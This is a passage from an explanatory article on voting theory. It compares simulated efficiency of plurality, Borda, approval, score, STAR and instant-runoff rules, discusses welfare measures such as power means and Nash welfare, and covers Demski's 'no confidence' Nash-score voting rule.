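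This model is simple enough to solve with algebra. For *m* candidates and a very large electorate, *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, endolith's transcription, gives the formulas √(3*m*)/(*m* + 1) for plurality and √(*m*/(*m* + 1)) for the Borda count.

| Number of candidates | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 95.3% |

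Approval voting scores 87.5% with three candidates, slightly more than the Borda count. *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, reproduces Weber's results by brute force, giving 75.1% for plurality and 86.5% for the Borda count with three candidates.

Even with two candidates, the score is below 100%, because a majority vote ignores how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to the other. A voter's utilities for the two candidates differ by 1/3 on average, and the square root of the average squared difference is about 0.408. In a large electorate, the score is 1/3 divided by 0.408, or about 81.6%.

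The Borda count approaches 100% as candidates are added because Weber assumes that each voter's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Neighbouring places in the ranking are then equally far apart in utility on average, which matches Borda's equally spaced points. Plurality approaches 0% because a first choice reveals less and less about the voter's other preferences.

Candidates in this electorate differ in popularity only by chance, so large elections are nearly always close. Bordley (1983), in *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, allowed voters' preferences to be correlated. He simulated six rules and concluded that approval voting seemed good for mass elections. Bordley (1985), in *A precise method for evaluating election schemes*, used better measures and more simulations, and ranked the Borda count first in general circumstances. Copeland's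 rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins and losses, came second, followed by approval voting and finally what he called majority rule.

*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) added electorates like the one with L, M and R, in which voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. Merrill drew the positions from bell-shaped distributions and varied the number of issues and how widely candidates were spread. The table gives some of his efficiency scores for five candidates and honest voters, as reported by Accurate Democracy. In the last two columns, voters and candidates have independent positions on two issues.

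| Rule | Random utilities | Candidates spread as widely as voters | Candidates spread half as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70% | 74% | 22% |
| Instant runoff | 82% | 91% | 52% |
| Approval voting | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| Black's procedure | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Borda count | 95% | 98% | 96% |

Plurality and instant runoff do badly when candidates crowd into the centre, for the same reason that M lost. Central candidates split the first choices of central voters, while a candidate at the edge has no rival for the voters on that side. When positions on the two issues were correlated, plurality fell to −1%, slightly worse than picking a winner at random. In an earlier simulation by John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen, also reported by Accurate Democracy, 1,000 voters chose among four fairly central candidates. Plurality elected the candidate furthest from the centre in 38% of elections,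 while Condorcet's method elected the nearest in 87%.

Weber and Merrill used different utility scales. Merrill rescaled each voter's utilities before adding them, which gives every voter the same stake when there are two candidates. In two-candidate elections, all rules therefore score 100% on Merrill's scale, but about 82% on Weber's.

### Smith's case for score voting

The mathematician Warren Smith has made the boldest claims for this method. In a study from 2000, which he summarises in *Bayesian Regret for Dummies*, he tested about 30 rules under 144 combinations of settings. He varied the numbers of voters and candidates, how the program generated utilities, and the voters' strategy and ignorance. He modelled ignorance by adding random errors to the utilities voters acted on. Allowing for statistical noise, score voting had the lowest regret in all 144 cases, whether voters were honest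 or strategic.

Smith published regrets for two settings, each with five candidates. We can convert these regrets to VSE because he also gave the regret of a random winner. One setting has 20 voters with random utilities, and the other has 50 voters whose utilities depend on two issues.

| Rule | Random utilities, honest | Random utilities, strategic | Two issues, honest | Two issues, strategic |
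|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 97% | 79% | 95% | 77% |
| Borda count | 91% | 53% | 90% | 52% |
| Instant runoff | 78% | 39% | 76% | 39% |
| Plurality | 68% | 39% | 62% | 39% |

Score voting has the highest figure in every column, but the Borda count with honest voters beats score voting with strategic voters by 91% to 79%. Smith's ranking therefore assumes that voters are equally strategic under every rule. If more people vote strategically under one rule than another, we would have to compare figures from different columns.

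As expected, score voting leads among honest voters, because its ballots record how much people like each candidate. Its lead among strategic voters depends on how Smith modelled strategy. His voters learn from artificial polls which two candidates are the frontrunners, then exaggerate their preference between those two. On a ranked ballot, they put one frontrunner first and the other last, so the frontrunner more voters prefer wins under both plurality and instant runoff. Smith acknowledges that ranking the frontrunners this way is not always the best strategy under instant runoff.

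Smith's frontrunners seem to have been no more popular than the other candidates. His regret figure for strategic plurality is 0.915, which is about what we would get by picking two of the five candidates at random and letting the 20 voters decide between them by majority. The average margin in such a vote is about 3.52 votes, and each voter's utilities for the two candidates differ by 1/3 on average, so the winner's total utility exceeds the loser's by about 1.17 units. The winner is therefore about 0.59 units above the average candidate. The best of the five is 1.50 units above average, so the regret is about 0.915.

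In real elections, polls usually identify candidates with substantial support, so Smith's model probably exaggerates the harm from strategic voting under plurality and instant runoff. Strategic score voters can give full marks to candidates other than the frontrunners, so a popular outsider can win even when the polls are useless.

According to *Bayesian regret (executive summary)*, a page on Smith's website, the method would remain valid even if nobody could ever measure human utilities. This is true of the arithmetic, because the program assigns the utilities itself. But to apply the results to real elections, we have to assume that real people's utilities follow similar patterns to the simulated ones, including how much stakes differ from person to person.

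### Quinn's study and STAR voting

In 2017 Jameson Quinn, who had objected to Prasad's fairness argument for approval voting, ran the study that made the name VSE popular. Quinn wanted an electorate structured more like a real one, so the simulated voters have positions on many issues, grouped into clusters such as social or economic policy. Within each cluster, voters belong to camps with similar views, and some camps care more than others. Two voters in the same camp on social policy may be in different camps on foreign policy.

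Quinn tested rules with honest voters, with strategic voters, and with only the runner-up's supporters voting strategically, which he called one-sided strategy. He also sorted the elections by difficulty. In almost half, the Condorcet winner was also the honest plurality winner, so any reasonable rule should do well. About 9% resembled the election with L, M and R, where instant runoff eliminates the Condorcet winner too early, and about 2% had a Condorcet cycle. Quinn expected a rule's results within each type to be more reliable than its overall score, because changing the electorate mostly changes how common each type is.

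Score voting, ranked pairs or STAR voting did best, depending on the type of election and the strategy. Ranked pairs is a Condorcet method that accepts head-to-head results from the most decisive to the least, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In STAR ("score then automatic runoff") voting, voters score the candidates, and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff. The same ballots decide the runoff, each counting as one vote for the finalist it scores higher.

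The runoff in STAR voting protects a majority when only the minority votes strategically. Suppose 55 voters score P at 10, Q at 6 and R at 0, and 45 score Q at 10, P at 6 and R at 0. If everyone votes honestly, P wins under score voting by 820 points to 780. If the 45 lower their score for P to 0, P drops to 550 and Q wins. Under STAR voting, P and Q are still the finalists, and P wins the runoff by 55 to 45.

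But the runoff can also reduce welfare, because it ignores how strongly voters feel. If voters in the 100-voter example write their utilities on the ballot, score voting elects C, but STAR voting elects B, who beats C by 55 to 45 in the runoff. If voters stretch their scores to fill the scale, score voting elects B, but STAR voting elects A, who beats B in the runoff.

Several differences may explain why score voting always led in Smith's study but not in Quinn's. Smith's study dates from 2000, before STAR voting existed. Smith compared electorates of honest voters with electorates of strategic ones, while Quinn's one-sided strategy gives an advantage to voters who exaggerate. Quinn's voters also differ in how much they care about the outcome, and score voting captures this only if voters who care less use less of the scale. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, we cannot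 tell how much each difference contributed.

### Welfare and resistance to strategy

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, gave each of 54 rules two scores that don't require predicting how strategic voters would behave. Efficiency is the share of elections in which honest voting elects the candidate with the greatest total welfare. Unlike VSE, it ignores how much welfare is lost when another candidate wins, but they found that measuring average welfare made little difference to their results. Resistance to strategy is the share of elections in which no group of voters who all prefer some other candidate could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

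For example, suppose 45 voters rank three candidates P, Q, R, another 40 rank them Q, P, R and the other 15 rank them R, Q, P. Plurality elects P, but the 15 can elect Q by voting for Q. The Borda count elects Q, but the 45 can elect P by ranking Q last. Instant runoff eliminates R and elects Q, and no group can get a result it prefers by voting differently. The election therefore counts towards the resistance score of instant runoff but not towards those of plurality and the Borda count.

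The simulations used six kinds of electorate, all with three candidates. Two came from surveys in which people rated politicians. The German Politbarometer surveys from 1977 to 2008 provided 126,637 elections, and surveys of US voters from 1972 to 2008 provided 847. The other four were artificial: two were based on random rankings, one on positions on a single issue, and one on positions on eight issues. The table shows results from the German surveys.

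| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, ratings copied | 100% | 18% |
| Score voting, ratings stretched | 95.5% | 70% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 72% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 85% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% | 98% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77% |
| One ballot drawn at random | 51.8% | 100% |

Score voting is perfectly efficient if voters copy their ratings onto the ballot, because the study defines the best candidate as the one with the highest sum of those ratings. Its lead over the Borda count and approval voting nearly disappears when each voter stretches their ratings to fill the scale. Drawing a ballot at random is exempt from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because the result depends on chance, but it elects the best candidate only about half the time.

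Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff. Green-Armytage and colleagues thought it the best compromise between efficiency and resistance. Switching from it to approval voting would gain 0.2 percentage points of efficiency but lose 26 points of resistance.

They also proved that changing a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one cannot make most rules easier to manipulate. The proof covers any rule under which a majority that knows the other ballots can always elect whoever it wants. Suppose such a rule elects P and no group can profitably change the result. Then no majority prefers another candidate to P, since that majority could have elected its choice. No other candidate is therefore the Condorcet winner, so the changed rule still elects P. Voters who prefer Q to P also cannot make Q the Condorcet winner, because they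 already rank Q above P and are not a majority.

The resistance score measures opportunities for strategic voting, not how often voters would use them or how much harm would result. To use one, a group may need to know everyone else's ballots and coordinate thousands of its own. An election counts as vulnerable even if the strategy would raise total welfare, as when the voters at 8 switched from R to M. Instant runoff's high resistance is therefore a reason to expect its results in practice to resemble those under honest voting, but it does not measure welfare when voters are strategic.

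### Which rankings survive a change of assumptions

The most consistent finding for elections with three or more candidates is that plurality has low efficiency when voters are honest. Plurality did worse than the Borda count and approval voting in Weber's, Merrill's and Smith's studies and in the German survey data. In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) used ratings from US presidential election surveys and found that approval voting and a Condorcet method produced very similar average welfare, while plurality produced significantly less.

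The order of the better rules varies more between simulated electorates. The Borda count beat approval voting by 5 points in Merrill's electorate with random utilities, but by only 1 point in his two electorates based on positions on two issues. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that a positional scoring rule had the highest or joint-highest efficiency among ranked rules in five of their six electorates. In the sixth, where voters and candidates differed on a single issue, every positional rule did worse than the Condorcet methods. With one issue there is always a Condorcet winner, and that candidate tends to be close to the average voter.

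Efficiency scores from the German surveys had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the US surveys, but only 0.59 with those from the one-issue electorate. The agreement between the two countries' surveys is some evidence that the results do not depend on one party system. But both sets of scores use ratings of well-known politicians as utilities, and these ratings may not be comparable between people.

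Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit reached similar conclusions in 2025 after testing 36 rules on simulated electorates whose voters held positions on issues. The simulations took almost a million hours of processor time. Condorcet methods and the Borda count produced the most welfare, and instant runoff and plurality did significantly worse. Holliday and Pacuit scored each election separately and averaged the scores, so high-stakes elections counted no more than others. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) extends simulations of instant runoff, plurality and Condorcet methods to voters who rank only some of the candidates, as many do in real elections.

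Accurate Democracy reports that in Merrill's simulations, instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner more often when voters were less certain where candidates stood. This is likely because voters' mistakes spread first choices more evenly, so central candidates are less likely to be eliminated early. Instant runoff still elected the Condorcet winner less often than a Condorcet method did.

Strategic voting can improve or worsen a rule's results, depending on the model. In Smith's study, it cut plurality's score with random utilities from 68% to 39%. Lehtinen's simulations, published in 2008, found that strategic voting significantly increased how often plurality elected the candidate with the most welfare. His voters maximised their expected utility, which can mean voting for a more widely liked candidate instead of a favourite who has little chance of winning. Approval voting did fairly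 well in his simulations whether voters were honest or strategic.

Some recent studies still leave out strategic voting. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), which compares rules for electing parliaments as well as single winners, assumes that everyone votes honestly and describes its results as a best case for each system. Others try to model strategy better. Hardy's *Strategic Voting and Utilitarian Outcomes* compares several rules using voters who consider both how much they like an option and how likely it is to win.

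### Candidates who do not appear at random

Most simulations try every rule on the same candidates, but in real politics the rule affects who stands. Under plurality, two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and both lose, so parties hold primaries and press minor candidates to withdraw. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) estimated how often losing candidates could gain by entering or leaving a race. Of the eight rules he studied, plurality gave them the most reason to leave.

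This affects plurality's score in two ways. If parties reduce the field to two candidates, plurality does as well as any other rule that follows the majority, so simulations with five random candidates exaggerate vote splitting and score plurality too low. But regret compares the winner only with the other candidates on the ballot. If C never enters the race in the 100-voter example, the regret from electing B is zero, although C would have given voters 1.15 more units each on average. The simulation does not count this loss, even if the rule itself kept C out.

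Voting rules can also change what candidates stand for. Merrill's results suggest that under plurality and instant runoff, candidates who want to win should not all move to the centre, because they would split the votes there. A simulation that gives candidates the same positions under every rule leaves out this effect. In 2023, Robbie Robinette proposed a version of the efficiency score that lets candidates move, then compares the welfare the winner provides with the most that any candidate could have provided from their original position.

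Candidates also decide which voters to court. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) uses simulations to estimate how much candidates gain by becoming more attractive to particular voters. When voters differed on a single issue, candidates under instant runoff gained much less from courting the quarter of voters who liked them least than they did when voters formed clusters. Ordinary efficiency scores don't measure these incentives, which could change how candidates campaign and govern.

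Simulated elections are also independent of one another, while real elections affect later ones. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that voting for a compromise candidate can raise welfare in one plurality election, but that if people do it habitually, new parties find it very hard to challenge the two largest. Voters may then miss better candidates for decades, and the established parties have less reason to govern well. A simulation would count the gain in the first election but not the later losses.

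## Welfare measures that reward compromise

Most simulations score a winner by total welfare and ignore how that welfare is distributed among voters. Abram Demski, a researcher who posts on LessWrong, used an example about political plunder to argue that electing the Condorcet winner can be a mistake. Changing one number in the example led him to doubt total welfare as a measure too.

### Plunder and compromise

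Suppose there are three voters, each loyal to a different party. Any party that wins will take everything it can from the other two voters and give it to its own. An independent would rob all three voters and keep the proceeds, but is slightly worse at robbery, so each voter keeps a little. With smaller numbers than Demski's, the utilities might be:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total welfare |
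|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Party 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Party 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The independent beats each party's candidate by two votes to one, because only that party's own voter prefers its candidate to the independent. The independent is therefore the Condorcet winner, but has the lowest total. Demski thinks the total gives the right result.

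Demski then changed the example so that the independent steals less. If each voter keeps 3 units instead of 1, the independent's total is 9, which is still the lowest. But 3 units for everyone now looks like a fair compromise, and he felt some pull towards electing the independent.

A commenter replied that the compromise is not a good one, because every voter would prefer to pick one of the three parties at random. A one-in-three chance of 10 units is worth about 3.33, which is more than 3. In this example, comparing the independent with a random draw always gives the same result as comparing total welfare, because every voter prefers the draw exactly when the independent is worth less than 3.33 to each of them, or less than 10 in total.

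But whichever party the draw selects, two voters end up with nothing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that this can be a reason to refuse such a gamble. They imagine a stranger who can give one of two medicines to two children who are going blind. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), but nobody can tell in advance which. The second gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it seems better for both.

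Suppose the stranger would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would do badly under the second. She knows she would make this choice whichever child it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine even without knowing which child it is. By the same reasoning, someone who would elect the independent over each of the three parties should also elect the independent over a party drawn at random.

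This argument requires rejecting Harsanyi's Pareto condition, which favours any lottery that is better for everyone in expectation. It will not persuade a supporter of total welfare, who would choose the second medicine even if its victim were known. But it shows that people who care about equality can consistently turn down the lottery.

Demski instead told the commenter that a voting rule should discourage transfers from losers to winners, because repeated fights over the same resources can destroy value in the long run.

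### A fixed pie

In Demski's other example, a group votes on how to divide a pie. If 100 people divide 100 units equally, each gets 1 unit, but any 51 of them could vote to share the pie among themselves and get about 1.96 each. If those 51 then hold their own vote on how to divide it, 26 of them can take the whole pie and get about 3.85 each.

Total welfare is 100 in all three cases, so every division has a regret of zero. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) divides by the difference in total welfare between the best option and a random one. If all the options are divisions of the same pie, that difference is zero and VSE is undefined. Such elections have no effect on a rule's score in a study that mixes them with others, no matter how narrow the groups the rule rewards.

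Demski worries that this hides how the size of a winning coalition affects government. He cites the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who argues that rulers provide more public goods when they need more supporters to stay in power. A rule that lets small coalitions win could therefore reduce total welfare over time, but a simulation of separate elections would not show the loss.

Another commenter pointed out that a person with twice as much pie may not be twice as happy. If each person's utility is the square root of their slice, total welfare is 100 for the equal division, about 71 when 51 people share the pie and about 51 when 26 do, so total welfare alone favours equality.

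Demski accepted that this is usually realistic, but replied that it matters little when the transfers are small compared with what people already have. Suppose everyone starts with 100 units, and utility is the square root of a person's total wealth. Dividing the pie equally now gives a total welfare of 1,004.99, and sharing it among 51 people gives 1,004.98, so the total barely changes even though the winners may have robbed the losers.

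### From the average to the worst-off voter

Several welfare measures favour compromise more than average utility does. Minimum welfare is the utility of the voter who does worst. Nash welfare is the product of voters' utilities, usually measured relative to what each voter would get without an agreement. Taking the *n*th root of this product, where *n* is the number of voters, gives the geometric mean, which can be compared with the average.

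These measures belong to a single family, the power means, which Armstrong and Mattei use to judge voting rules by more than the total. For utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and a power *p*, the power mean is

[(*u*₁^*p* + … + *u*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as total welfare. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, low utilities count for more, and the mean approaches the lowest utility.

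In the 100-voter example, the utilities of A, B and C are 6, 5 and 3 for each of 55 voters, and 0, 5 and 10 for each of the other 45. If we measure from 0 and ignore the no-agreement level of 4 for now, the power means are:

| Power *p* | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 3.30 | 5 | 6.15 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 0 | 5 | 5.16 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0 | 5 | 4.38 |
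| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 5 | 3 |

C has the highest mean until *p* falls to about −0.17, and B has the highest below that. A reader who finds the average too harsh on losers has to decide how far to lower *p*, and the example doesn't suggest a particular value.

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, explains why anyone would use this particular family. Apart from a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps, he imposes three requirements on a ranking of outcomes that treats people alike and improves whenever someone gains at no cost to others:

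- Someone who is equally well off under two outcomes should not affect which of the two ranks higher.
- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number should not change the ranking.
- Moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap narrows and the total stays the same, should never make an outcome worse.

The first requirement means that we can transform each person's utility and add up the results. The second allows only powers and logarithms. The third excludes powers above 1. If we added up squares, for example, two people with 5 units each would score 50, while one with 10 and one with nothing would score 100. This leaves the power means with *p* no higher than 1. The minimum is the limit of this family as *p* falls towards minus infinity, and Moulin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest and so on.

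Moulin's radio example shows how the average, Nash welfare and the minimum treat people who are willing to compromise. Five people share a radio with five stations. Two of them each like only one station, which nobody else likes. The other three are more flexible. Each likes two of the remaining three stations, and each of those stations is liked by two people.

Maximising total welfare means never playing the stations that please only one person, so the two inflexible listeners get nothing. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off listener means playing each of those two stations for two sevenths of the time and each of the others for one seventh. Everyone then hears something they like about 29% of the time, and the flexible listeners gain nothing from being easier to please. Maximising Nash welfare gives every station an equal share of the time, so the inflexible listeners hear something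 they like 20% of the time and the flexible ones 40%.

The measures also require different information about utilities. How total welfare ranks the options depends on the unit chosen for each person's utility, but not on the zero. The Nash welfare ranking doesn't depend on the units. In the 100-voter example, tripling the utilities of the 55 multiplies every option's product by 3 to the power of 55, so the order stays the same, and nobody has to decide whether one voter's unit is worth as much as another's. But adding 1 to someone's utilities can change the order, so Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person. Minimum welfare requires comparing people's levels of utility to tell who is worse off.

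Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under Nash welfare a tiny change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose a policy raises nine people from 10 units of utility to 20 and lowers a tenth from 0.01 to 0.00001. The nine gain 90 units in total, and the tenth might not notice the loss. But the policy lowers Nash welfare, because the product of the nine people's utilities rises by a factor of 512 while the tenth person's utility falls by a factor of 1,000.

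The plunder example has the same difficulty. Each party leaves two voters with nothing, so its Nash welfare and minimum welfare are both zero. The independent would win under either measure even if each voter kept only 0.01 units. Demski wanted a measure that rewards compromise when the independent is worth 3 to each voter, but he did not think the independent deserved to win when worth only 1.

### Bargaining from a no-agreement level

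Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the product as a solution to bargaining, not as a measure of social welfare. He asked what agreement two rational people would reach if each could benefit from working with the other and neither could affect the other without consent. He set each person's utility to zero if they did not cooperate, so each utility is a gain from the agreement. He also allowed them to agree on lotteries.

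He required the solution to meet three conditions:

- No other available agreement is better for both people.
- If the situation is the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- If some agreements that the two would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

The units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so the choice of agreement in a bargaining problem must not depend on them. Nash proved that only the agreement with the largest product of gains meets this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

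The proof starts with that agreement and rescales both people's utilities so that each gains 1 from it. No available agreement can now have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could mix a small chance of it with the original agreement, and the product of their expected gains would be greater than 1. The proof then uses a larger set of agreements that contains all the real ones and stays the same if the two people swap places, with gains that still add up to at most 2. In that set, the first two conditions select a gain of 1 each. The real set also contains this agreement, so by the third condition it is the solution there too.

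In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions such as a pen, a ball and a knife. In the agreement with the largest product, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. The two utility scales are arbitrary, so the higher total does not show that the second agreement is better. Rescaling either person's utilities would not change which agreement has the larger product.

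Elections differ from this kind of bargaining because they bind the losers. They also usually offer a short list of candidates and no lotteries, and Nash's proof does not work without lotteries. We can still multiply voters' gains, but we need another reason to do so.

*Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* models candidates who compete by choosing policies. The probability that a person votes for a candidate closely follows that person's preferences. Competition then leads to the policy that maximises a form of Nash welfare, a measure that rewards compromise. This policy is also the most likely to win unanimous support.

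A product of utilities can measure the chance of unanimity. Suppose each person in the 100-voter example independently accepts an option with a probability equal to one tenth of its utility to them. The chance that everyone accepts it is the product of these probabilities, which is 0.5 to the power of 100 for B and 0.3 to the power of 55 for C. Both are minuscule, but unanimous acceptance of C is about 22 times as likely. If voters instead accept any option with a utility of at least 4, all 100 accept B and only 45 accept C. The option most likely to get everyone's consent therefore depends on how people decide what to accept.

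### A ballot with a "no confidence" score

In a follow-up post, *Nash Score for Voting Techniques*, Demski turned Nash's solution into a voting rule. Voters score every candidate from 0 to 10, as in score voting, and also score "no confidence", which stands for rejecting all the candidates and holding a new election. The count has three steps:

1. On each ballot, subtract the "no confidence" score from the candidates' scores.
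2. Eliminate any candidate who is now below zero on at least one ballot. If nobody is left, "no confidence" wins.
3. For each remaining candidate, multiply the scores from all the ballots. The highest product wins.

The "no confidence" score is the voter's no-agreement level, so an option's welfare counts only if everyone consents to it. This rule combines consent and welfare, two goals that voting theorists usually treat as rivals. Among options that everyone consents to, a given total gain produces the highest product when voters share it equally. If one candidate is worth 2 units more than no agreement to every voter, and another is worth 1 unit more to half the voters and 3 more to the rest, their total gains are equal. But for each pair of voters, one from each half, the product is 4 for the first candidate and 3 for the second, so the first wins.

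Demski called his own rule "patently absurd" because one voter can block everything. In the 100-voter example, B is the only option that nobody values below 4. If one of the 45 scores "no confidence" at 6, B is eliminated too, and the other 99 voters each get 4 units instead of 5. A voter could do this by lying, but in a national electorate somebody will also honestly prefer no government to any of the candidates.

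Rules that maximise minimum welfare are similarly fragile. In *Voting system philosophies*, a page on an electoral methods wiki, Kristomun associates these rules with consensus and with Rawls, and notes that a voter can force a different result by claiming that a candidate would be absolutely unacceptable. Methods that use chance, such as the consensus lotteries of Heitzig and Simmons, can discourage such claims.

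Demski considered dropping "no confidence" and having voters score candidates from 1 to 10. A voter could then favour one candidate over another by a factor of at most 10, so nobody would have a veto. But strategic voters would mostly give 1s and 10s. If everyone did, each candidate's product would be 10 to the power of the number of 10s they received, so the candidate with the most 10s would win, as in approval voting. Demski suggested adding a runoff, as in STAR voting, to encourage voters to use the scores in between, though he warned that a pair of near-identical candidates could then cause problems.

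### A majority threshold

Another of Demski's repairs keeps "no confidence" but lets a majority overrule a minority. If at least half the voters put a candidate at or below "no confidence", the candidate scores zero. Otherwise, the rule multiplies the scores of the voters who gain from the candidate and ignores everyone else.

The repair does badly in the 100-voter example. With a no-agreement level of 4, option C scores zero because 55 voters get less than 4 from it. B is worth 1 unit more than no agreement to everyone, so its product is 1. A is worth 2 units more to each of the 55, and the rule leaves out the 45 who get nothing, so A's product is 2 to the power of 55, or about 36 quadrillion. A therefore wins, although it has the lowest total welfare and 45 people refuse it, while everyone accepts B.

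The repair also makes the result depend on the units. If we measure utility in units one tenth the size, every gain becomes ten times as large. The product for B becomes 10 to the power of 100. The product for A becomes 20 to the power of 55, which is smaller by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 28, so B wins. The original product gives the same result in any units because it includes the same number of voters for every option. Leaving some voters out removes this independence from units, which is the chief advantage of Nash welfare.

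A candidate can even improve their score by making a voter worse off. A voter who gains 0.5 units halves the product. If the candidate instead makes that voter worse off than under no agreement, the rule leaves the voter out and the product doubles, provided fewer than half the voters are at or below zero.

Demski recognised that ignoring everyone below the no-agreement level was a serious weakness, and hoped that a proper game-theoretic analysis of bargaining under a majority threshold would do better. In the comments on *Nash Score for Voting Techniques*, a reader suggested treating "no confidence" as an ordinary candidate that can win or lose. Demski thought this would give more reasonable results than his own fixes. This approach would also stop treating each person's consent as a separate condition.

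The original rule suits groups whose members really can opt out. Demski mentions a community deciding whether to move to another city together, and where to go. Nobody has to move, so a plan cannot bind people who reject it. Even there, he would require only that enough people join to make the move worthwhile, and would let each person say who else would have to come for them to join.

### Where to put zero

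Nash welfare avoids comparing one person's units of utility with another's, but its result depends on where zero is set. If zero is a no-agreement level of 4, B is the only option in the 100-voter example that passes Nash's test, because A leaves 45 people below that level and C leaves 55. If zero is a utility of 0, C also passes and beats B, with a geometric mean of about 5.16 against 5, even though nobody's preferences between the options have changed. The winner switches from C to B when zero is raised past about 0.75.

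The choice of zero also determines the result in Demski's plunder example. Suppose failing to elect anyone would be worth −1 to each voter, slightly worse than being robbed. We chose this value because it makes the result match Demski's intuitions. Measured from −1, a party gives its own voter 11 units and the other two 1 each, for a product of 11. The independent's product is 8 when each voter keeps 1 unit and 64 when each keeps 3. Maximising Nash welfare now means rejecting the independent in the first case and electing the independent in the second.

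Moulin makes the same point about locating a facility on a street. Suppose the street is a mile long, and one person lives at the western end and another halfway along, each wanting the facility as close as possible. If each person's welfare is zero when the facility is a mile from home, Nash welfare puts it midway between the two homes. But no location on the street is more than half a mile from the second person. If each person's welfare is instead zero at the worst location for them on the street, Nash welfare puts the facility at the second person's home. Both zeros seem reasonable, and with either one, total welfare is the same at every point between the two homes.

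Allowing lotteries, as Nash did, makes the result change less abruptly, but it still depends just as much on where zero is set. With zero at 0, the Nash Lottery gave C a 57.5% chance of winning in the 100-voter example. With zero at 4, C's chance drops to 11.5% and B has the remaining 88.5%. Everyone then gets more than 4 units on average, so everyone has a reason to agree to the lottery, although the 55 voters would still get only 3 if C won.

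Voters who know how the rule works will try to move their own zero, the utility they say they would get without an agreement. Moulin shows that claiming a higher zero always helps a person under Nash welfare, as long as some option still passes. Suppose someone gets 10 units from one option and 5 from another. With a zero of 0, they double the first option's product relative to the second. If they claim a zero of 4, their gains become 6 and 1, and they multiply the first option's relative product by six. They would gain nothing by multiplying all their utilities by the same number.

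Zero points can be unfair even when people report them honestly. Demski points out that people with more resources usually have better alternatives to an agreement, so Nash welfare supports redistribution only moderately. Suppose a rich person has 20 units under the current policy and would have 18 without an agreement, while a poor person has 3 and would have 1. Each gains 2, so the product of their gains is 4. A tax that moved 1 unit from the rich person to the poor one would change their gains to 1 and 3 and lower the product to 3. If gains were measured from 0 instead, the same tax would raise the product from 60 to 76.

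## What can be proved about welfare without simulation

Simulations show how voting rules perform in the electorates that researchers program. A proof can cover every electorate of a certain kind, but it needs assumptions about utilities because ballots don't show them. Average-case results assume that utilities follow a known probability distribution, and identify the rule with the greatest expected welfare. Worst-case results assume much less and put a bound on how much welfare a rule could lose.

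Most of these results concern rules that use only rankings. In the 100-voter example, 55 voters rank the options A, B, C and the other 45 rank them C, B, A. C has the greatest total welfare, but no one could tell that from the rankings alone.

### What each place in a ranking is worth

If all we know about a voter is that they rank a candidate second, our best estimate of that candidate's utility to the voter is the average utility of second choices. Adding up such estimates for every voter gives the candidate's expected total welfare. The candidate with the highest expected total therefore wins under a positional scoring rule that gives each place its expected utility as points.

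If a voter's utilities for three candidates are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest is 3/4 on average, the middle one 1/2 and the lowest 1/4. Using these averages as the points for first, second and third place gives the same winner as the Borda count (A in the example), because the averages are equally spaced.

Weber had already shown that with such utilities the Borda count is the best scoring rule as the electorate grows. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) proved that, for any number of voters and any distribution of utilities, no rule that uses only rankings has greater expected welfare than the scoring rule with these points. They assumed that all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) reached the same conclusion while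 allowing a voter's utilities for different candidates to depend on each other, as when some voters like all the candidates more than other voters do. Their result still requires that each voter's utilities be independent of other voters' and that the distribution treat all candidates alike.

The best points depend on the distribution. The table gives them for three distributions, with the points rescaled so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0.

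| Utilities | First | Second | Third | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
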